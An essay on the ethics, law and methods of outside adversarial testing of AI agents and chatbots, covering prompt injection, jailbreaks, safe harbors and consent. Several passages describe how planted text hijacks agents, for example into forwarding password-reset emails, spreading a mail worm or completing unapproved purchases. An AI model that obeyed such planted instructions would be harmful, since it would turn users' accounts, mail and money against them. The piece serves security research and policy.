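# Adversarial testing of deployed AI products: ethics and methods

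## Testing AI products that someone else runs

Adversarial testing means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Companies do this to their own AI products. Academics, security firms and hobbyists also do it from outside, to chatbots, browser agents and coding agents that customers already use. Outside testers cannot see most of the system they are attacking, the company may change it at any time, and a successful attack can affect people who never agreed to take part.

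Outsiders test AI products partly because companies publish so little about their own tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety documentation of AI agents on the market, covers Comet, a browser from the company Perplexity that carries out tasks by itself. The survey found research from Perplexity on resisting one kind of attack, but no published safety results for Comet and no documented testing by third parties. Perplexity may well have tested Comet in private, but its customers have no way to check.

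### What the product consists of

A deployed product is an AI system that a company runs for real users. It includes a language model, the company's standing instructions to that model, filters, tools and the interface. An agent is a product that takes actions, such as browsing, sending mail or running code, as well as writing text.

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a well-reviewed kettle and order it. The user is already logged in to the shop and to an email account. The code around the model, called the harness, opens the shop's page and converts it into a screenshot or into text with a number attached to each button and link. The harness sends this to the model along with the company's instructions and the user's request. The model returns a next step, such as clicking a particular button. A filter then checks for signs of an attack or for forbidden content. Many companies also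 put a filter in front of the model. If the filters find nothing, the harness performs the click in the user's own account, with the user's saved address and card. Some products ask for approval before a sensitive step. According to the index, ChatGPT Agent does this, while Comet continues without asking once the user has started it.

The shop's page combines material from several sources. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that 92% of web pages carry material from third parties, and that the median site among the top thousand includes material from 66 of them. An ordinary browser keeps track of where each piece came from, so an advertisement in its own frame cannot press the shop's checkout button. Converting the page for the model removes most of this information about origin. The advertisement and the button reach the model as text in the same message, so someone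 with no rights in the user's account can write text that persuades the model to use the user's rights. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is input a user gives a model to make it produce something its rules forbid. For example, a user asks a browser agent for text it refuses to write, then presents the request as fiction and gets the text. The text appears on that user's own screen and doesn't change anyone else's session, though it can lead to harm if the user does something with it.

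Indirect prompt injection affects other people's sessions. The attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the text redirects what the agent does for its user. The US standards agency NIST also calls this "agent hijacking". In the kettle example, the attacker could post a product review containing instructions that send AI agents to a different seller or into the user's mailbox. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes an imaginary email assistant that receives a stranger's message telling it to find password-reset emails, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) notes that such an attack may need no input from the user.

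Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, complains that people keep using it for jailbreaks. The confusion matters for testing because the two attacks involve different roles. A researcher trying a jailbreak is both attacker and user, but an injection also needs a victim, who must be either the researcher or a stranger.

### Four places to run the test

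The settings below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic. The order isn't exact because many replicas call a vendor's real model, and a good replica can resemble the product more closely than the model alone does.

| Setting | What the researcher attacks | What a success can show | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private replica | An imitation of the product, with invented mail, pages and contacts | This kind of attack can work | Nobody outside, except a vendor whose model the replica calls |
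| Bare model | The vendor's model, through the programming interface that developers use | This model follows planted instructions, and how often | The vendor, whose computers do the work |
| Live product, own accounts | The real product, on pages and accounts the researcher set up | The vendor's actual defenses let the attack through | The vendor, and anyone the agent contacts |
| Live public content | Whatever agents happen to read what the researcher planted | The attack reaches real users through real channels | Strangers, their agents and the site that carries the text |

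*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and began the testing of injection on real applications. The team built a replica, a chat application with tools for searching, fetching pages, reading and sending mail, looking up contacts and keeping notes. Every tool returned content that the team had prepared, and the application could not contact any real system, so the team could run experiments that nobody should run on a live mail service. In one, a mail assistant read a poisoned message, opened the address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, where other assistants could pick it up in turn. This showed that a worm written in plain English was possible. The team could not copy the defenses of commercial products, which companies mostly keep secret, so the experiment left open whether any product then on sale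 would have stopped the worm.

Testing a model apart from the product makes it practical to run very large numbers of trials. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that attacks succeeded against every model. The organizers gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, according to the paper on the contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). These figures are for models in staged tasks. A company that builds a browser agent on one of these models adds its own instructions, filters and approval steps, which may block the attack. It also gives the agent access to a logged-in mailbox and a saved credit card, which makes a successful attack more harmful.

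Greshake and colleagues also tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, without involving anyone else. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page was open, so the researchers wrote their injections into web page files on their own computer, opened them in Edge, and chatted with Bing Chat. They found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak but let the same sort of text through when it was inside a page, which they could not have learned from a replica. They had less success with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Injections worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger applications. The team could not work out exactly why, because the rules Copilot uses to choose what it reads were proprietary.

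Tests that use only the researchers' own accounts can still affect other people. A mail agent can write to a stranger, and a shopping agent can place an order with a real shop. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. If the shop had been real, its staff would have had to fill the order.

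Greshake and colleagues planted no injections in public sources that other users could retrieve, and they told OpenAI and Microsoft what they had found. In one of their attacks, a small injection on a web page made the model search for a second, longer one. Testing this on Bing Chat would have meant putting an injection where the search engine could index it and other people's sessions could retrieve it, so they ran the attack only on the replica. As a result, they could argue, with some anecdotes in support, that injections found through search would work in principle, but they had not shown it.

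Other people seem to have been less careful. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub, where programmers share code and AI agents now sort incoming bug reports. In 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 hidden passages meant for AI agents, of which 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent. Six of the 43 sent data to logging services that security researchers like to use to prove that an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws, so some of this was probably research. Nakibly and Babo still counted it as attack, because the logging services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell research from a malicious attack. They also counted passages labelled as tests if they asked the agent to run commands, because an attacker can easily add such a label. They set aside 11 probes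 that could do no harm and were clearly tests.

Planted text also lasts. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in bug reports that the maintainers had closed months earlier.

### What is already on the open web

A researcher can also study public injections without adding any, by counting those that others have written. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, added material from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and reviewed the 31,206 matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 15,387 injections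 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the team searched the other two sources specifically for pages with such phrases. Common Crawl yielded 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The true figure is higher by an unknown amount, because a phrase search misses unusual wording, other languages and text inside images, and the archive holds little from behind login screens.

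Only 13 of these passages are meant to obtain secret data. The largest group, 8,894 passages, is meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, usually by making it produce garbage. There are 4,093 meant to keep personal or copyrighted material from the system, and 3,096 meant to make a bot reveal that it is one. One passage can count under several aims. About 87% of all the passages are invisible to a human visitor.

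Khodayari and colleagues then tried 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarize the page. They supplied every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When pages were reduced to plain text, the models followed the injection 3.9% of the time, and the smallest models did so 8% of the time. With the raw response from the web server, the rate fell to 0.2%, though a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The team says the test does not measure how complete agents behave. The differences between formats help explain why, since each product's harness converts pages in its own way and an outsider usually does not know how.

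Google's security staff ran a similar search of Common Crawl and also found mainly pranks, attempts to get promoted in AI answers, and efforts to deter bots. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a low base.

Even a single test prompt on a public page would add meaningfully to the risk if it were a working attack and the page were busy. Injections appear on only eight pages in a million, so an ordinary user's agent will seldom meet one by chance, and any it does meet will probably contain a nonsensical instruction.

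### Who has a stake

The vendor runs the agent, pays for the computing and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Often another business provides the vendor's agent to the user, such as an employer that gives it to staff or a shop that puts a chatbot on its help page. That business has its own data in the system but usually cannot fix the model. The user's account, mailbox and payment card are at risk.

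Tests can also affect bystanders, who are easy to forget because they never use the product. An injection test on the kettle order could involve the shop, the seller who loses the sale, everyone whose messages are in the user's mailbox, and a colleague who receives a strange message from that mailbox. The researcher also has a stake in the test, since they could gain a paper or a reward, or lose their account or a lawsuit.

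The last party is a later attacker, who can read the published account of a test and reuse its method. Greshake and colleagues published all their prompts anyway, arguing that openness would speed up work on defenses. Khodayari and colleagues published the injections they had collected but withheld the addresses of the pages where they found them, and gave access to the full data only on application. Google saw no significant reuse of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This is mildly reassuring about publication, although Google's scan left out most social media.

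Testing a replica raises few questions about permission, but it leaves open the large question of whether the real product would have behaved the same way. Testing the bare model has a similar problem, since a model that obeys planted text is still some distance from end-to-end success, in which the whole chain works, from the planted text to a harmful effect in the real product. The vendor can permit tests on the live product, perhaps through a safe harbor, a promise not to punish research that follows stated rules. It is unclear whether that permission can also cover other people the test affects, such as a colleague who gets a strange message, or how anyone would check the result if the vendor changed the product the following week. When a test uses public content, it is hard to say who could agree to it or how the researcher would learn whom it had reached. A researcher who finds a flaw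 still has to work out whether the vendor regards it as one, whether a bug bounty, a program that pays for valid reports, will accept it, and who else should hear about it before an attacker does.

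## Permission from the company: terms of service, computer-crime law and safe harbors

Authorization is permission from a system's owner or operator to test it. For an AI product, this is usually the vendor, and what customers may do usually depends on the terms of service, the contract they accept when they open an account. Those terms mostly forbid what a tester wants to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms for popular products, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.

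Suppose a researcher pays for an ordinary account on a browser agent, connects the agent to a mailbox of invented messages and hides a prompt injection in one of them. The agent reads that message and forwards the others to the researcher's second address. The mailbox contains nobody else's data, but the vendor's terms forbid adversarial prompts.

The researcher had no permission under the contract, so the vendor may close the account or even sue. Computer-crime law defines authorization separately, and breaking a contract may not be enough to make someone a criminal. Permission also doesn't determine whether the test was ethical, because breaking a contract can be justified and a tester with full permission can still do wrong, for instance by letting the agent forward the injection to strangers.

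### What prosecutors will charge

The main federal law against hacking in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorization. Read broadly, the second offense would cover anyone who breaks a website's terms. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a May 2022 chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors, rules out charges on that basis.

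Under Department of Justice policy, prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knowingly entered an area closed to them. Breaking the terms of a service open to the public isn't enough. The department's announcement listed embellishing a dating profile and paying bills at work as examples of conduct that doesn't by itself warrant charges. The researcher with the invented mailbox stayed inside their own account, so they should face no charge under this policy.

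The answer changes if the injection makes the agent fetch another customer's mail, because the researcher has reached data that was closed to them. It also changes if the vendor tells the researcher in writing to stop. Once the researcher has received and understood an unambiguous letter, the department treats any further access as unauthorized. An automatic email announcing an account ban could plausibly have the same effect, though the policy doesn't mention one.

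The policy also predates products whose rules are partly written in plain English. A vendor might rely on a sentence in the model's standing instructions to keep an internal document private. If a researcher uses prompts to get the model to reveal the document, it is unclear whether they have crossed a boundary set by "configuration" or merely worked around an instruction.

Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case, even where a charge would otherwise be possible, if the evidence shows good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results mainly to make the class of products being tested, or the people who use them, safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

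An injection that forwards a user's mail is clearly a security flaw. A chatbot that steers Black renters toward worse housing, or an image generator that produces sexual pictures of real people, is harder to classify as one because nobody has broken into anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, warns that existing protections may not cover research on discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language or synthetic intimate imagery. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

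This gap matters less for a bias researcher who stays in their own account, because the rule on terms of service applies to research on any subject. It would matter a good deal for a researcher who continued after receiving a letter from the vendor.

The policy has other limits. It is guidance for federal prosecutors that defendants cannot enforce in court, and a later administration could replace it, just as it replaced a 2014 policy. It also does not stop companies from bringing civil suits under the same Act. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking because of the way it had probed the model. Separately, in certain jurisdictions, knowingly getting a model to generate particular kinds of image or video is a crime, even if the purpose is to test the safeguards and the vendor has given permission.

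### The copyright ruling

Researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. An exemption already existed for good-faith security research, but researchers doubted that it covered work on bias and other harmful output. They asked for a new one in the round that ended in October 2024.

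In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the Office recommended refusing the proposed exemption. She called the research socially important but concluded that the methods the applicants described did not appear to violate section 1201.

One of those methods was opening a new account after a ban, with a different credit card and phone number. Most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person had no authorization, because the login check still works as designed. Limits on how many requests a user may send are not locks in the legal sense either, because they don't require users to supply anything, such as a password, to gain access. The Copyright Office took a similar view of jailbreak prompts and prompt injection, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Breaking into the login system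 could still violate section 1201, and so could defeating encryption for AI research that has no security purpose.

The Office added that it did not approve of opening new accounts after a ban. Doing so may also carry more risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a clear order to stay out can end a person's authorization.

The Office reasoned that an exemption would have changed little anyway, because vendors control the platforms and can close accounts, restrict purchases or alter a model in the middle of a study, whatever copyright law allows. It quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. The Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule, accepted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Researchers did not get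 the exemption, but they did get a helpful reading of the law that they can cite if a company threatens them. The Office itself called the record behind that reading thin in places, and a court could still disagree.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the timetable for the next round of exemptions, which has begun. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research will probably continue. It has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to file evidence and opponents until February 22, 2027, with replies due a month later. Researchers who want an exemption for AI work therefore cannot expect one before October 2027.

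### Lawsuits and account bans

A vendor can stop a test without going to court by closing the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They describe only one case in detail, to protect the other researchers. An artist, one of Longpre's co-authors, had shown that Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

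The rest of the paper's evidence on obstacles comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work. Some had reason to choose tamer attacks, for example in text instead of images or tool use, because they could not predict how a company would react. They were also unsure what they could publish, and some findings circulated only among a small circle of personal contacts. Vendors' access programs for researchers often did not answer applications, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped.

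These discussions can't show how common such problems are because, as the authors acknowledge, they leave out people who were discouraged from testing at all. The authors are also researchers asking for better access. But if the accounts are broadly right, the published record will contain too few tests of the most dangerous attacks.

The team also compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. In early 2024 some had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The team found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety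 after reading a draft of the paper, though the team thought the new scope was still ambiguous.

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any conflicting terms of service for the research. In a technical safe harbor, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and to restore the account of any good-faith researcher it has suspended. A researcher with only the legal promise can still lose access during a study.

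In return, researchers would have to test only the systems that the vendor lists, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service, damage data or violate anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data by accident, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

### The HackerOne safe harbor, clause by clause

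In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which it describes as a companion to the one it introduced in 2022 for conventional security research (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne supplies only the wording, and each company that adopts it makes the promises on its own behalf, about its own systems.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins by recognizing good-faith AI research as authorized activity. This wording matters because hacking law depends on whether the activity was authorized, and a company that has called the research authorized would find it awkward to argue otherwise in court.

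HackerOne's definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's, but it replaces "security flaw or vulnerability" with "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A chatbot that discriminates between renters produces an unintended outcome, so research on it qualifies even if the problem isn't a security flaw. The definition still requires researchers to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. Withholding findings until the company pays may count as bad faith, as may causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competitor. A private replica for research should be acceptable under that last item, since it doesn't compete with the company's product.

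The protection applies only to research that the researcher reports to the company while its program is active. This works well for someone who has found a flaw, but it is less clear whether the protection covers a team that tries 500 attacks and finds no flaw. The safest course for that team would be to send the company its results anyway.

The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. In the invented-mailbox case, this would set aside the ban on adversarial prompts. The exemption removes the usual reason for suspending an account, but an automatic system might still suspend the researcher, and the company does not promise to prevent this or to restore the account. In Longpre and colleagues' terms, this is a legal safe harbor with only a small part of a technical one.

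The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections on an AI system that is "in scope". According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting the AI safe harbor does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could adopt it and still leave its most important agent out of scope.

If a third party takes legal action against the researcher, the company will state that the research was in good faith, if the researcher asks and the company has the information. This could help the researcher's defense, but the company does not offer to pay for a lawyer.

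The last clause limits everything to systems the company owns or controls. This is a severe restriction for AI products, because so many of them combine the systems of several companies. A shop with a chatbot on its help page can authorize attacks on the chatbot, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the vendor whose model produces the answers, even though every attack goes to that vendor's computers. Likewise, in the mailbox case, the agent's vendor cannot give permission on behalf of the company that runs the mail service. GitHub's safe harbor for security research addresses a related problem. GitHub may pass the substance of a report to another affected company, but only after telling the researcher and getting that company's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher.

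HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, a power Anthropic and Meta had kept for themselves in 2024, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Neither assurance is in the text that companies adopt, so a researcher would be relying on the company to follow HackerOne's advice.

### Which companies have adopted it

HackerOne turns on its older, security-only safe harbor by default for new programs. Companies must opt in to the AI version, and those that do get a badge on their program page, so a researcher can check for it before starting.

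The January announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but a customer may run a program without the AI safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. OpenAI's disclosure page welcomes good-faith hackers and refers them to its bug bounty rules, but the page itself contains no promise not to sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, had reported that none of the seven developers in the 2024 comparison offered comprehensive protection. The closest equivalent to HackerOne's text in that comparison was OpenAI's extension to academic safety research.

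The large developers prefer arrangements that leave them more control. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants and commissions them for particular jobs, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows outsiders to look for reportable vulnerabilities, but only through actions "minimally required" to show that one exists. One successful injection proves a flaw, but estimating how often the attack works may take hundreds of attempts, so this rule suits statistical studies much less well than reports of individual flaws.

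### The argument for testing without permission

The case for testing without permission rests on three premises: the product puts many people at risk, the vendor's own tests miss flaws, and the vendor can refuse permission or make it conditional on the researcher's silence. If all three are true, a researcher who waits for permission may leave users exposed to a danger that nobody outside the company can measure.

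Many people use these products, and a browser agent with access to mail and a credit card can do real damage. A critic can answer that the size of the risk shows only that somebody should test the product, not that any particular outsider may, and that a careless test on a product with millions of users could itself hurt a lot of people. This is a good reason to restrict the kind of test, but a weak objection to the researcher with the invented mailbox, whose attack reaches nobody else and uses little of the vendor's computing. For tests of that kind, even a modest potential benefit to users outweighs the computing used.

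The evidence that vendors miss flaws comes from what outsiders have found after release. Longpre and colleagues list discoveries including jailbreaks in less widely spoken languages and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the vendor's customization service. But an outsider's discovery doesn't prove that the vendor had missed the flaw, because the company may have known about it and decided that a fix would cost too much, or already been working on one. Vendors also arrange to learn from outside testers, as they did with the Gray Swan contest.

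Even so, the public can't tell whether the vendor missed a flaw or knew about it and left it in place, and users face the same danger either way. Longpre and colleagues add that outsiders largely cannot reproduce companies' reports on their own testing, and that companies choose whom to invite. These are strong arguments for independent testing, but they support testing without permission only where independent researchers can't get permission on reasonable terms. The case for testing without permission therefore depends mostly on the remaining premise.

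Companies' refusals to permit this research are well documented, if unanswered applications and terms that prohibit the research outright count as refusals. There is less evidence that companies silence researchers. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a flaw without notice from the company, but it also says that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A 90-day delay is normal in security research, and most people in the field would not call it silencing. The claim that a company silences researchers is more convincing when it sets no end date, or can decide after publication that the researcher acted in bad faith.

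Vendors have a serious reason for refusing to offer a safe harbor. A researcher testing a jailbreak and a criminal using one may send exactly the same text, and the vendor sees only that text and an account name. If good-faith researchers were exempt from the rules, criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor should depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. It would protect only people who can show that they reported the flaw promptly, kept the details confidential and touched nobody else's data, so criminals would gain nothing by posing as researchers.

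That reply works for lawsuits, because a company can wait for the facts before deciding whether to sue. It works less well for account bans. A vendor that sees an apparent attack has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut off the account, because a real attacker could continue while it waited for a disclosure report. Longpre and colleagues accept that this is the hard part of a technical safe harbor. They suggest that universities or other trusted organizations vet researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys, with each organization responsible for any misuse. For companies that won't share the decision about who gets access, they propose an appeals process that restores accounts quickly. However, vetting helps people at well-connected universities most, and an appeal comes too late for a study that needed uninterrupted access to one version of a model.

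So the objection justifies suspending suspicious accounts, at least until someone at the vendor can review them, but not suing a researcher whose good faith is by then clear, or refusing to say what research the vendor would accept.

The argument has to hold for each vendor separately. If a company offers a program that covers the product, allows enough attempts to measure something and permits publication after a fixed delay, a researcher has little excuse for going around it. If the company prohibits all adversarial testing and doesn't answer requests, the researcher with the invented mailbox has a good ethical case for breaking the terms, and under current Justice Department policy should not face federal charges for that alone. They should still expect to lose the account. The ethical case also covers only the test itself. A vendor's refusal to cooperate may weaken its own claim that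 researchers should have asked first, but not the claims of anyone else whose messages, website or money the agent might touch.

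## Consent of users, website owners and bystanders

People give informed consent to a test that may affect them when they are asked and agree, knowing what it involves and what the risks are. People can consent only for themselves, with a few exceptions, such as parents consenting for young children.

A vendor's permission does not replace anyone else's consent. Suppose a vendor invites outsiders to attack its mail agent, and a researcher's friend offers their mailbox for a realistic test. The vendor has agreed to attacks on its software, and the friend has accepted the risk to their account. But the mailbox also contains messages from the friend's doctor, sister and employer. If the attack works, the agent may send those messages to the researcher without the senders' consent. The vendor can't consent for them, and neither can the friend, at least for anything they wrote in confidence.

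It wouldn't help much for the vendor to add a line to its terms of service saying that users may become part of security tests. Few customers read the terms, so their agreement would hardly be informed, and the doctor and the sister may never have accepted the terms.

### The Menlo Report

In 2009, network researchers were debating whether they could infiltrate botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked, to study them. Most of the computers' owners did not know that criminals or academics were using them. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), that debate led to *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. The report adapts the three principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, a guide for medical and behavioral research, and adds a fourth.

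Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, which normally requires informed consent, and protecting those who can't decide for themselves. If a prompt injection could make an agent write to a stranger, the stranger has a claim to be asked for consent. Many users of a homework chatbot are children, whose own agreement would not be enough.

Beneficence means weighing the risks of a study against its benefits, reducing the risks and keeping people's data confidential. A researcher who has already made a shopping agent buy from a fake store twenty times would learn little from repeating the attack on a real store, and the store's staff would have to deal with the consequences.

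Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. A small shop's chatbot is an easy target because the shop probably has no security staff to notice the test. A team that chose such shops because a large company would have blocked the test would put the burden on the businesses least able to bear it.

Respect for law and public interest includes complying with the law and being open about methods. A team that tests whether an agent leaks personal data must follow data protection law when handling any leaked data, even if the vendor approved the test.

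The US Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived without offering a replacement, as Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a study of ethics in research on AI hacking agents, found that all but two of the security conferences it examined still refer authors to the report directly or indirectly. The report's principles remain valid, but nobody is now responsible for working out how they apply to, say, an agent that acts for a user who isn't watching.

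### When consequences and rights disagree

Researchers who apply the Menlo principles carefully can still get two different answers. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) explain why in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. Beneficence comes mainly from consequentialist reasoning, which favors the action with the greatest net benefit. Respect for persons comes mainly from deontological reasoning, which starts from duties and rights and rules out some acts against a person however much good would result.

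One hypothetical dilemma involves an AI system that matches job applicants with employers and that the public believes is biased by race and gender. Thieves steal the company's data, including the model and every past application, and post it all online. A research group takes a copy. Many applicants then publicly ask everyone to delete the data, and all the public copies disappear, but the group still has its own. The dilemma is whether the group may use the applications to measure the bias.

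On consequentialist grounds, the research group should study the applications, because doing so could make hiring fairer for many people. Kohno and colleagues rule out the obvious harms by assuming that the group will publish nothing that identifies an applicant and that anyone who loses a place under a fairer system will find another job they want. On deontological grounds, the group should not study them, because the applicants have a right to privacy and have said what they want done with their data. The group would be using them as a means to help others. Leaving out their names doesn't solve this, because it would be wrong to study the applications at all. The group would also have to keep its copy of the applications after publication, in case the company challenged the results.

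Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is right. They designed the case to make the two approaches conflict, and left out the uncertainty of real research. That uncertainty often strengthens the rights-based argument, because a study that is certain to violate people's rights might not produce the expected benefits. A real research group would also have other options. It could send the system invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender, and compare the matches. This would produce less data and might waste some employers' time, but it wouldn't use anyone's private history.

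The same conflict arises, in a milder form, when a researcher plants an injection where strangers' agents will read it. If the injection makes each agent do something trivial, the harm to each user is close to zero, and the findings might protect millions of people. But each agent has still followed instructions from someone its user didn't choose. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers not to pick whichever ethical framework supports a plan they have already made. That is tempting here because the consequentialist argument is easy to make.

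### The "hypocrite commits"

The best-known dispute about consent in security research concerned the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rather than an AI product. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, where outsiders can propose code changes. They submitted deliberately flawed changes to the kernel without asking the developers who review such changes. The study became known as "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a code change).

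The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper. Open-source developers and security researchers condemned the experiment as unethical, and the authors withdrew the paper.

According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers had not realized that they were enrolling people in an experiment, and had not obtained approval from their institutional review board, the university committee that reviews research on people. During peer review, they were told to contact the board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research.

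The board's decision has some basis in US rules, which define a human subject as, roughly, a living person about whom a researcher collects information. The kernel study can be described as research on a process for checking code. Kohno and colleagues think that the researchers and the board both missed the connection to human subjects. But the board decided only whether the study fell under its jurisdiction, not whether the experiment was acceptable. Even if it applied its definition correctly, the developers had still been deceived and had spent their time on code that the researchers knew to be bad.

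AI testing could easily produce the same result. A researcher who posts prompt injections in public bug reports to see which coding agents follow them can truthfully describe this as a study of software, but the project's maintainers would have to read the reports and clean up after any agent that followed them. A board might well decide that the study involved no human subjects, but treating that decision as approval would repeat the mistake.

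Review boards are useful for studies that involve interviews or consent forms, which they understand well, but they are much less reliable for studies of live systems. Kohno and colleagues note that American boards can often assess only the direct treatment of research subjects, and that many European institutions have no formal ethics review of research ideas. ACM CCS, a leading security conference, tells authors that a board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

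Partly because of the Linux case, conferences set up their own ethics committees. These have the technical knowledge that university boards lack, but they see a paper only after the experiment is over, so they can punish a bad test but not prevent it. Hantke and colleagues discuss two proposals for earlier review: registering a study's plan in advance, as medical researchers do, and creating review boards that several institutions share.

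### What USENIX asks of live experiments

The 2026 guidelines of USENIX Security, another leading conference, cover "experiments with live systems without informed consent", including tests of interfaces to models that the public can't otherwise inspect.

Before such an experiment, researchers should carefully analyze what could go wrong for people using the service for their own purposes and for the provider, including computing costs, staff time and corrupted data. They should look for ways to minimize even small risks, by running a smaller experiment or using another method, even a harder one. The paper should then explain why the method was necessary, what the team did to reduce the risks, which risks remained and why the team could not remove them. A similar earlier experiment is not enough to justify a new one.

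This is a demanding standard for a team that wants to try a thousand injections on a live browser agent. The team would have to explain why it couldn't run most of them on a replica. It would also have to consider the vendor's security staff, who might spend a day investigating what looked like a real attack.

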